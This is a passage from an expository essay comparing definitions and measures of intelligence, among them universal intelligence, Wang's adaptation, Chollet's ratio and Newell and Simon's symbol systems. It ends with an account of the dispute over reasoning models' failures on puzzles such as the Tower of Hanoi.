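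$$\Upsilon'(\text{AIXI}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Upsilon'(\text{any agent that starts differently}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the supposedly perfect agent scores at most 0.01, and an agent that makes one different move and then does nothing scores at least 0.99.

AIXI can also score badly if the measure stays the same but its initial probabilities are changed. Leike and Hutter give it "dogmatic" initial probabilities, which make it nearly certain that it will lose all future reward if it departs from some arbitrary rule. AIXI then follows the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and it can't learn that its belief is false without breaking the rule. If the rule is a bad one, AIXI's score on the original machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. By contrast, a system that only predicts a sequence recovers from a bad choice of machine because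 it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, and the bound on its total number of errors rises only by a constant.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. The obvious defence is that a natural machine would give sensible results, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural machine. The most notable attempt was to look for machines that other machines can easily imitate, which failed because the required average over machines does not exist. We could instead require a short translator to some trusted machine, but we would still have to choose which machine to trust.

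Dropping the weights doesn't avoid the problem either. Without them, one agent clearly beats another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But if two agents ever act differently in the same situation, there is an environment that leads them to that situation and then rewards the first and punishes the second, and another that does the reverse. So no agent clearly beats any other, even one that acts at random. The measure's rankings therefore come entirely from the weights, which embody an assumption about which environments an agent is likely to meet. That assumption may be reasonable in practice, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

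The weights also concentrate on very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, so on a typical machine the ability to hold a conversation or run a laboratory would barely affect the score. If two agents both master the simple environments, the complex ones still decide between them in theory, but the margin would be too small for any practical test to detect.

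### From a definition to a test

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out all shorter programs, and no general method can tell whether each of those will ever finish running. Legg and Hutter thought this was acceptable in a definition. They compared it to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, although no one can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If randomness were defined as passing a particular set of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all.

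An approximation can replace $K$ with a measure that also counts running time and is therefore computable. José Hernández-Orallo had already done this in his C-test, which consists of letter sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g. The C-test gave plausible results for people, but Legg and Hutter objected that it only tests prediction, whereas an intelligent agent must also act.

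*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed a more ambitious test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test. It was meant to work for any biological or artificial system, present or future. An examiner could stop it at any time and get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran. Unlike $\Upsilon$, the test uses environments chosen to separate good agents from bad ones. It starts with very simple environments, then adjusts their complexity and the speed of interaction to how well the agent is doing. Its score reflects how complex and fast an environment the agent can cope with, whereas $\Upsilon$ averages over all environments. This avoids giving nearly all the weight to trivial environments, and it makes speed count.

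Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a prototype on people and on Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. Both did the same exercises, through different interfaces. People did not clearly outperform Q-learning, even though it could not have held a conversation or made a cup of tea. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, later concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". The possible reasons they listed were that it did not adapt to the agent as the full proposal required, used patterns that were too simple, covered a narrow range of environments, and included no noise or social behaviour.

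Those reasons are plausible, but the prototype may instead have come closer to $\Upsilon$ than its designers wanted. Legg and Hutter had warned that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The designers rejected the result because they were already confident that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Almost everyone would agree with them, but it means they were still using human-level performance to judge a test that was meant to do without it.

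The tests by Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) did at least show that one can evaluate a learning algorithm on environments generated from a theory instead of a hand-picked set of mazes and puzzles. Legg and Joel Veness built their own approximation of $\Upsilon$ and, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), welcomed the idea of a suite of tests that each emphasise a different aspect of intelligence. Such a suite is sensible engineering, though it gives up some of the appeal of a single number. Chen (2026) continues the search for a common scale in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, which covers six candidate definitions. Maximising reward is one of them, but Chen prefers a definition that combines the ability to predict accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

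### Resources and built-in skill

Another objection is that $\Upsilon$ does not account for the resources an agent uses. Because the environment waits for the agent's move, a machine that thinks for a century before each action gets the same score as one that needs a second. Several earlier definitions, including Wang's, treat limited resources as part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". They are superfluous if every real system has limited resources anyway, and wrong if they would make us deny that a machine with vastly more resources is intelligent. Legg and Hutter also note that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

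The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but it doesn't show that resources are irrelevant. A program may find a proof by trying every possible string of symbols, and a mathematician may find the same proof by seeing what to try next. Most people would say that only the mathematician showed intelligence. Legg and Hutter would call this a difference in efficiency. The choice of definition affects what researchers aim for, since on Legg and Hutter's definition adding hardware to a crude method can make a machine more intelligent.

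The measure also does not depend on whether an agent learned its skills or had them from the start. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a perfect conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine succeeded in a huge range of environments, they would not care how it did so. Leike and Hutter prove that, in a version of the measure where later rewards count for less, an agent can score arbitrarily close to AIXI by storing AIXI's first moves in a table and doing anything after that. Such an agent would count as almost perfectly intelligent without learning anything from its experience.

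In practice such a table is impossible. If the agent can receive any of ten inputs each turn, a table for the first 20 turns needs about $10^{20}$ entries. Any agent that could exist and do well in very many environments would therefore have to learn, and fast learners score higher on $\Upsilon$ because slow learners miss rewards. But this makes learning a practical necessity, not part of what intelligence means. If intelligence is instead skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, then judging it requires knowing what the designers put in as well as what the agent can do.

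### Optimisation and open-ended intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has a similar view but includes resources. He describes intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, where optimisation means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in the agent's preferences. To measure it, list the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent wants them, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. If $n$ of $N$ outcomes are that good, the optimisation power in bits is

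$$-\log_2 \frac{n}{N}.$$

An agent that gets one of the best 64 outcomes out of 1,024 has exerted 4 bits of optimisation, and one that gets the best outcome has exerted 10. Dividing the number of bits by the time, computing power and materials the agent used gives a measure of its efficiency.

This measure doesn't require a reward signal or a reference machine, but it has comparable problems. The number of bits depends on how one divides the future into outcomes, just as $\Upsilon$ depends on the language used to describe the environments. Calculating it also requires knowing what the agent wants. An observer who can attribute preferences after the fact could say that a rock rolling to the bottom of a hill achieved its goal. The measure is most useful when there is independent evidence of the goal, as there is for a chess player or a company.

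Ben Goertzel held a similar view in 2006, when he defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". He has since come to favour what he calls open-ended intelligence, and he suspects that AI will eventually go beyond optimisation. He objects that a mind can develop in ways that no goal fixed in advance describes. A child who becomes a composer comes to care about things that she could not have understood at the age of four, and this seems to be part of her growing intelligence. $\Upsilon$ reflects such a change only through its effect on rewards that the environment has already fixed.

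Defenders of optimisation reply that we do not count every change of goals as growth. If the child had lost interest in everything after a brain injury, her goals would have changed too. When we call one change growth and the other damage, we prefer some directions over others, and a mind that moves in the preferred direction is still optimising in a broad sense. This reply answers the claim that intelligence could do without preferences altogether. It is weaker against Goertzel's point about measurement, because the standard by which the composer has grown may not have existed when she was four, for her or for anyone testing her. But his alternative is hard to use as a working definition, because it includes no agreed way to tell growth from drift. An engineer who adopts $\Upsilon$ can at least sample some environments and compare two agents.

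## Intelligence as adaptation and efficient learning

An agent can score highly on universal intelligence or optimisation power using skills it had from the start. Some researchers take intelligence to be the ability to cope with situations that nothing prepared the agent for, so they don't think a high score alone shows it. Similarly, a student's full marks in an exam are poor evidence of how well she learns if she had already seen the questions.

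This view also changes what a general machine must be able to do at the start. A writer in The Hinternet argued that AGI is impossible, taking it to mean a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. After readers objected, the writer accepted that defenders of AGI usually mean a machine that could learn to perform any such task. It wouldn't need to know Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia, as long as it could learn the language when it first encountered it.

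### Wang's conditions

Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". "Insufficient" is stricter than "limited". A pocket calculator's memory is limited but sufficient for every sum it accepts. For Wang, a system has sufficient knowledge of a problem if it has a procedure that solves it perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can run that procedure in the time available. He thinks people need intelligence when they lack either one, as they usually do.

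An intelligent system must therefore work under three conditions:

- It is finite, so it has roughly constant speed and memory and must decide how to use them. This rules out AIXI, which considers every possible future before each action.
- It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value the longer it takes. This rules out a program that handles one problem at a time and takes as long as it likes.
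- It is open, so nothing restricts what people may tell it or ask of it, provided they use a form it can take in. This rules out a chess program, along with any system that gets by through refusing tasks it can't already do.

The other half of Wang's definition is adaptation, which means using past experience to predict the future and changing one's beliefs as new experience arrives. A single system has to do this within its lifetime. Evolution doesn't count, because mutations arise without regard to experience and selection then keeps the ones that work. Wang counts an attempt to adapt even if it fails. An investor who learns from twenty years of calm markets and then loses her savings in a crash has still adapted, because her decisions made sense given her experience.

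Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be an unchanging ability, which people call instinct in animals and computation in machines. On this view, a program that sorts lists has no intelligence, however useful it is. He admits that instinct is often better, since it is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. In a completely unpredictable environment, neither instinct nor intelligence works. Intelligence has the advantage only where the environment changes, but slowly enough for the past to remain a guide.

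Wang built his own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), around these conditions. For a statement such as "ravens are black", NARS stores a frequency $f$ and a confidence $c$ instead of a single probability:

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k},$$

where $w$ is the amount of evidence, $w^+$ is the part that supports the statement, and $k$ is a constant, usually 1. If 9 out of 10 ravens were black, $f$ is 0.9 and $c$ is about 0.91. If 900 out of 1,000 were black, $f$ is still 0.9 but $c$ is about 0.999. No finite amount of evidence brings $c$ to 1, so new experience can always change a belief. NARS also divides its time among many tasks according to their priority. Someone who asks it the same question twice may get different answers, because its beliefs and its other work have changed in between.

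In *What is Meant by AGI?*, Xu (2024) proposes a similar definition in the hope that researchers can agree on it. Xu defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources, "according to certain principles", and deliberately lets researchers describe those principles differently. This makes the definition easier to accept but less useful to an engineer, who has to know which principles to build in.

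### Experts who never run short

In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's paper. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agreed that coping with scarce knowledge and resources is a key sign of intelligence, but thought Wang's definition excluded two kinds of intelligent system.

One is the "resilient expert", which knows so much and has so many backup methods that it never lacks what it needs. Bees come close to this in navigation. They use landmarks, the sun's position, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and a running record of their speed and direction, so they can nearly always find their way. The other is the "fragile genius", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe herself. Crosby and Shevlin think most people in modern societies are fragile geniuses,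 since few could find food or build a shelter without the help of their culture. They suggest that a definition of intelligence should give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it performs them.

Wang's paper already contained a partial answer. His conditions apply to a system's overall situation, not to every task, so a bee could have all it needs to navigate and still show intelligence in other tasks. Crosby and Shevlin knew this, which is why they asked readers to imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. Wang has to classify that expert's ability as instinct, although he can add that the expert was intelligent while still acquiring the knowledge. The composer is less of a problem for him. She has no procedure that guarantees a good symphony, so she works with insufficient knowledge, and she still adapts in music even though she fails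 to look after herself.

Real experts rarely resemble the imaginary expert. Psychological research suggests that expertise transfers poorly even to similar fields, and that experts often respond inflexibly to changes within their own. A tax lawyer who stopped learning would give excellent advice until the law changed, and then her advice would get worse every year. Most people would still call her intelligent, but probably because they assume she could start learning again. If she had permanently lost that ability, it would be more natural to say that she had kept her skill but lost part of her intelligence. Crosby and Shevlin are right that people ordinarily count her skill as part of her intelligence too, so Wang's definition draws a sharper boundary but departs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

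### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also treats intelligence as adaptation but looks for an objective way to compare systems. He thinks that measures like Legg and Hutter's go wrong by assigning intelligence to software alone. Let $f_1$ be a program, $f_2$ the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ the environment, which turns behaviour into success (1) or failure (0). The result is

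$$f_3(f_2(f_1)).$$

If an engineer moves a walking program $f_1$ from an undamaged robot to one with a damaged leg, $f_1$ stays the same but the robot may now fail. Bennett calls the habit of judging $f_1$ by itself "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. Universal intelligence has the same problem, because the choice of reference machine can reverse its rankings.

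He therefore compares whole systems, including their bodies. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of tasks that systems $A$ and $B$ can complete, $A$ is more adaptable than $B$ when

$$T_A \supset T_B.$$

Wang (2022) points out in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that people can sometimes compare things by a property without being able to measure it, because some pairs can't be ranked or the property has no natural unit. Adaptability is one such property. If $A$ can repair tables, translate letters and play chess, while $B$ can only translate letters and play chess, then $A$ is more adaptable. But if $C$ can only play chess and swim, neither $A$ nor $C$ is more adaptable than the other.

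Bennett's comparison needs no weights for different environments, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. Applied strictly, it doesn't rank a person above a rat, because the rat can follow scent trails that the person can't. Counting tools as part of the person would help, but then the comparison would depend on which tools she has.

The comparison is meant to cover how quickly a system learns and how much energy it uses. To show why learning from few examples is valuable, Bennett imagines two people who see the same three demonstrations of how to fix a table. Both can then fix tables perfectly, but if one learns more from each example, she should also be able to fix something the other can't, such as a chair. Learning speed and breadth therefore go together if everything else is equal, which it rarely is in practice. For example, one learner may already know about chairs.

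Bennett counts a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to decide which questions matter, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. This standard describes the goal more clearly than "human-level" does, but it is demanding, since many plainly intelligent people have never planned an experiment.

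### Chollet's ratio

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objects in *On the measure of intelligence* (2019) to comparing machines and people by their skill at games, because researchers with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data can give a machine as much skill as they want. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency and uses four terms to specify it.

The scope is the set of tasks under consideration, so a system is intelligent only relative to a scope. Priors are what the system has before it learns a task, whether from a designer or from evolution. Experience is the information it gains while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system practised. Chollet measures this by the length of computer programs. A difficulty of 0.8 means roughly that the shortest program that solves the practice cases provides only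 a fifth of the information required for the shortest program that solves the real task.

For a single task and a fixed level of skill, a simplified version of his measure is

$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Suppose two systems become equally skilled at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, and both start with 1 arbitrary unit of priors. One needs 1 unit of experience and scores $0.8/(1+1) = 0.4$. The other needs 99 units and scores $0.8/(1+99) = 0.008$. Measuring only their final skill would miss that the first learned fifty times as efficiently. A task with no generalisation difficulty gives a score of zero, so a system gets no credit for repeating rehearsed answers. Chollet's full measure averages ratios of this kind over all the tasks in the scope and the different courses of training that could lead to the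 required skill, with more weight given to valuable tasks.

Bennett criticises Chollet's ratio for relying on program length, which brings back the dependence on a reference machine. Like universal intelligence, the ratio has no term for energy or computing power. Nobody knows how to measure a person's priors, either. The ratio is therefore more useful for designing fair tests than for calculating scores. Chollet used it this way to design the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. He chose puzzles meant to require only priors close to those humans are born with.

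### Are humans general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want to keep the emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". They propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and to do important tasks that people can't. They would measure SAI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks.

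They want a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite machine can do well in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems, so any method that does well has to rely on assumptions about the problems it is applied to. They call definitions based on matching humans inconsistent because, they argue, humans aren't general. They fault OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks.

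Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and that people mistake this specialized set of abilities for generality because they don't notice the tasks they are bad at. For example, Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him. They conclude that he isn't good at chess in any objective sense and only looks good compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

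Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of argument in 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men said that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis called brains "extremely general".

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or attention, and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. A rough count supports this. A rule that gives a yes or no for every pattern of 60 on-off inputs specifies $2^{60}$ answers, or about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$. In most such rules the answers follow no pattern, so they can only be stored as a full list. A brain that could store $10^{15}$ bits could hold less than a thousandth of that list.

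But this count applies equally to every machine anyone could build, including an SAI, and most of those patternless rules are useless. Generality therefore can't mean mastering every possible function. Hassabis's criterion, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A home computer with unlimited memory and time can also run any program, so theoretical capacity doesn't explain what is special about a brain. A more useful question is how wide a range of unfamiliar and worthwhile tasks a system can learn within realistic limits.

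Humans do very well by that standard. People have learned calculus, flown aeroplanes and written the chess programs that beat Carlsen, though evolution didn't select for any of these skills. Carlsen's losses show that human learning has a ceiling in chess, but not that it is narrow. Hassabis therefore seems right that human intelligence is unusually broad, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right that it makes a poor upper limit for AI.

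The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests, since many people already use AGI to mean a machine that could learn to excel at any important task. SAI also has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions. They would need to decide which tasks are important, and to measure how fast systems adapt, they would need to keep adding new tasks as systems master the old ones.

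### Lookup tables and evolved abilities

Block's lookup table becomes a harder case if it has a reply for every possible history of inputs, however long. Someone who taught it a new game would see it improve with practice, just as a good learner would. Wang would deny it any intelligence, because its maker fixed every reply in advance and it never lacks knowledge. It also scores close to zero on the simplified version of Chollet's ratio, because its priors are so large. But by Bennett's comparison, it is more adaptable than anything that completes only some of the tasks the table completes.

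Bennett can reply that his account covers hardware and energy and that nobody could build such a table, but this doesn't settle what intelligence means. He compares systems by what they can do, whereas Wang and Chollet also care how they became able to do it. A tester who shares Wang and Chollet's view can't judge a system's intelligence from its behaviour alone, and has to know something about its construction or history.

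Evolution raises a similar question about living things. A foal can stand within a few hours of birth, while a child takes about a year to walk. Few people conclude that the foal learns faster, since it inherited most of what it needed to stand. Wang's definition excludes that inheritance from the foal's intelligence, while Chollet's counts it as priors, which researchers would have to measure before comparing the two animals.

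One way to measure the priors humans are born with is by how much information the genome can carry. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it can carry at most about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte, which is small compared with a large AI model. But evolution arrived at those letters through the lives and deaths of an enormous number of organisms, so the priors look immense when measured by what it took to produce them.

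### Learning within a prompt

An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but it can still pick things up from its prompt. If a user explains an invented game and gives a few sample moves, the model can often play it, because each word it writes depends on all the text before it. The weights determine how that text changes the model's internal activity and therefore what it does next. In Wang's notation, the sequence of internal states $S$ changes with experience.

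Suppose a person with severe amnesia can follow the rules of a new card game while she keeps them in mind, but forgets them by the next day. We would still say that she showed intelligence during the game. Similarly, it is hard to deny that the model adapts during a conversation just because its weights are the same afterwards.

By Wang's definition, the model still falls short over longer periods. Every new conversation starts from the same weights, so its ability stays constant across conversations, which he considers the opposite of intelligence. Developers can reduce the problem with a harness that saves notes and adds them to later prompts. This works well for facts and instructions. It works less well for skills that take a lot of practice, because the prompt has limited room and people can't learn a skill like playing the violin just by reading a description of it.

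A sceptic may also doubt that the model learned anything from the prompt. The invented game might be a disguised version of one in its training data, in which case the examples only helped the model find a skill it already had. People also draw on existing skills when they learn a card game that resembles one they know. The difference between finding a skill and learning one is a matter of degree, which Chollet tries to measure as generalisation difficulty. A tester can raise this difficulty by making the game less like anything in the training data.

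Bennett predicts that LLMs like GPT-4 "always will" struggle with novelty because, he argues, they need very many examples and there are never many examples of something new. That fairly describes their training, in which they see far more text than a child hears, but it doesn't mean they need as many examples within a prompt. Training may be a slow way to produce a system that then learns quickly, much as evolution slowly produced animals that learn quickly. Models have also improved sharply on later versions of ARC, so "always" looks too strong.

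### Pretraining as experience or as priors

Pretraining, the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text, resembles evolution in that it normally ends before anyone uses the system. It also resembles learning, because it changes the system in response to errors on particular examples, whereas mutations are random.

In the simplified ratio, it makes no difference which of the two it counts as. Suppose that a model has 1 unit of built-in priors, gains 98 units of relevant information from pretraining and needs 1 more from the prompt. For a task with a difficulty of 0.8, its score is

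$$\frac{0.8}{1 + 98 + 1} = 0.008,$$

whether the 98 units count as priors or as experience. A tester who left them out would get 0.4. The serious mistake is therefore to ignore pretraining, which happens whenever someone is impressed by how few examples a model needed in its prompt without asking what it had seen before.

Whether pretraining counts as experience or as priors matters more on Wang's definition. If a model's life includes its training, it adapted for a while and then mostly stopped, like the expert who no longer learns. If its life begins when a company releases it, pretraining corresponds to evolution and most of the model's skill is instinct. Neither starting point is clearly right, but the choice can depend on the purpose of the comparison. Researchers comparing training methods should treat pretraining as experience, because they want to know how much skill each method extracts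 from the data. Someone who wants to know how a finished model will cope with an unfamiliar job should treat pretraining as priors and test the model on tasks those priors don't already answer.

Such tasks are hard to find. Only the part of the training data that helps with a task should count, and nobody has a reliable way to separate it from the rest. An adult who takes the same test also brings decades of experience. ARC avoids some of these difficulties by using puzzles that are supposed to need little beyond innate human knowledge. But a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, which gives it the kind of experience the benchmark was meant to exclude. Anyone who treats an ARC score as evidence of efficient learning therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model.

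## Intelligence as reasoning

Symbolic AI started with fixed procedures, which Wang treats as the opposite of intelligence. Its early programs proved theorems and solved puzzles step by step, and most did not improve with practice. Their designers thought that reasoning was the core of intelligence and that they could add learning later.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon turned this belief into a scientific hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system then carries out,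 as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

According to the hypothesis, such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This makes two claims:

- Sufficiency: any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.
- Necessity: anything that shows general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

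The sufficiency and necessity claims need different evidence. For sufficiency, Newell and Simon pointed to programs, such as those for chess, which had gone from playing legally to competing with serious amateurs. For necessity, they pointed to experiments in which people thought aloud while solving problems and programs reproduced their steps. They also counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory as evidence. That was the weakest part of their case, since a rival might not have been developed yet, and deep learning has since become one. They accepted that the hypothesis could be false.

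Neural networks mainly challenge the claim that symbol manipulation is necessary for intelligence. A defender can reply that neural networks run on digital computers, which manipulate zeros and ones. But if any pattern of bits counts as a symbol, the hypothesis means little more than that computers can be intelligent, and Newell and Simon meant more than that. LLMs are hard to classify because they take in and produce words, which are clearly symbols, but the weights that turn one word into the next don't obviously designate anything. Brooks's robots, which had no central representation of the world, and Dreyfus's view that human experts rely mostly on intuition also count against the claim that symbols are necessary.

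### Means-ends analysis

Newell and Simon added that symbol systems solve problems by search. Stating a problem requires a way to generate possible solutions and a test for whether one is correct. Generating solutions at random would usually take far too long, so the search needs guidance.

The General Problem Solver used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If the action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a subgoal.

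The Tower of Hanoi shows how this works. Three disks lie on peg A, with the largest, disk 3, at the bottom. The goal is to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

1. The main difference is that disk 3 is on A instead of C. Disks 1 and 2 are on top of it, and they can't wait on C because disk 3 has to go there. The subgoal is therefore to put them on B.
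2. Disk 2 can't move to B until disk 1 is out of the way on C. Moving disk 1 is possible immediately, so the first moves are disk 1 to C, disk 2 to B and disk 1 to B.
3. Disk 3 can now move to C.
4. The remaining difference is that disks 1 and 2 are on B. The same analysis gives disk 1 to A, disk 2 to C and disk 1 to C.

This takes seven moves, the fewest possible. But the method works so well only because someone specified that the largest disk matters most. A program that tried to place the smallest disk first would put it on C and later have to move it out of the way.

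### Why search explodes

If there are $B$ options at each step and the solution is $D$ steps away, the number of paths is

$$B^D.$$

In a simple equation such as $5x + 3 = 2x + 15$, each difference from the form "$x =$ a number" suggests one operation. Subtracting $2x$, subtracting 3 and dividing by 3 gives $x = 4$. Here $B$ is 1, so the search doesn't grow.

A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves. Looking 6 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining $30^6$, or about 730 million, sequences. A computer that examines a million sequences per second would take 12 minutes. Looking 10 moves ahead means examining about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ sequences, which would take the same computer nearly 19 years. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about 2 moves further in the same time.

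Choosing better options helps much more. A player who considers only 3 promising moves at each step must examine $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences to search 10 moves ahead. Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches. They concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence, because an intelligent system knows enough to avoid most of it.

Sometimes a better description of a problem removes the need to search. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners are the same colour, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board.

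Lighthill's 1973 report identified this combinatorial explosion as a general cause of AI's disappointments. Methods that worked on small puzzles failed as the number of possibilities grew, and the more successful programs relied on human knowledge of the particular problem. Newell and Simon largely agreed, and admitted that selective search usually only postpones the explosion. But they thought the task of intelligence was to avoid the explosion, while Lighthill saw the explosion as a reason to doubt that general-purpose programs would succeed.

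Newell and Simon thought brute force had become a much less promising way to play good chess, yet Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with an enormous amount of search. Fast hardware had postponed the combinatorial explosion far enough for chess, but that doesn't mean it can do so for problems in general.

### How reasoning models differ

A reasoning model is an LLM that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If 4 of a model's 16 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, training makes the steps in those 4 more likely and the steps in the others less likely.

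In Newell and Simon's terms, training improves the generator, so good steps come up sooner. Nobody has to write down the possible actions or rank the differences, as the designers of the General Problem Solver did. But nothing guarantees that each step is valid. The General Problem Solver could make only the moves its designers allowed, whereas a reasoning model can write that it is moving a disk from an empty peg. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a correct proof.

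*Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025) describes symbolic AI and neural networks as the two main approaches to AI. Reasoning models blur this old distinction because they are neural networks that learn to reason step by step.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple questioned how well this worked. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, suspected that scores on standard mathematics tests partly reflected problems the models had seen in training. They therefore used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

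- Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks.
- Checker Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a line in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answered without reasoning at length. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker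 Jumping didn't help, even though they then only had to follow it.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the tests. The models had scored zero on river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which are impossible to solve with a boat that holds three. In Tower of Hanoi, a long list of moves could exceed the output limit, and one model had written that it would stop to keep its answer short enough. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

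The objection about River Crossing was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. The objection about output limits explains much less. Lawsen estimated 10 tokens (pieces of text) per move, so 8 disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. He acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models stopped early by choice. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, which stopping early doesn't explain.

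A simpler explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $L$ moves without an error is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^L.$$

With an error rate of 1%, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally reliable at every step. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses the same formula but warns that real errors may be correlated and that the error rate may change. Some of Apple's results suggest a changing rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12 disks. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

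Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for only a few moves at a time removed the problem of long outputs, but the model still began to fail at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely.

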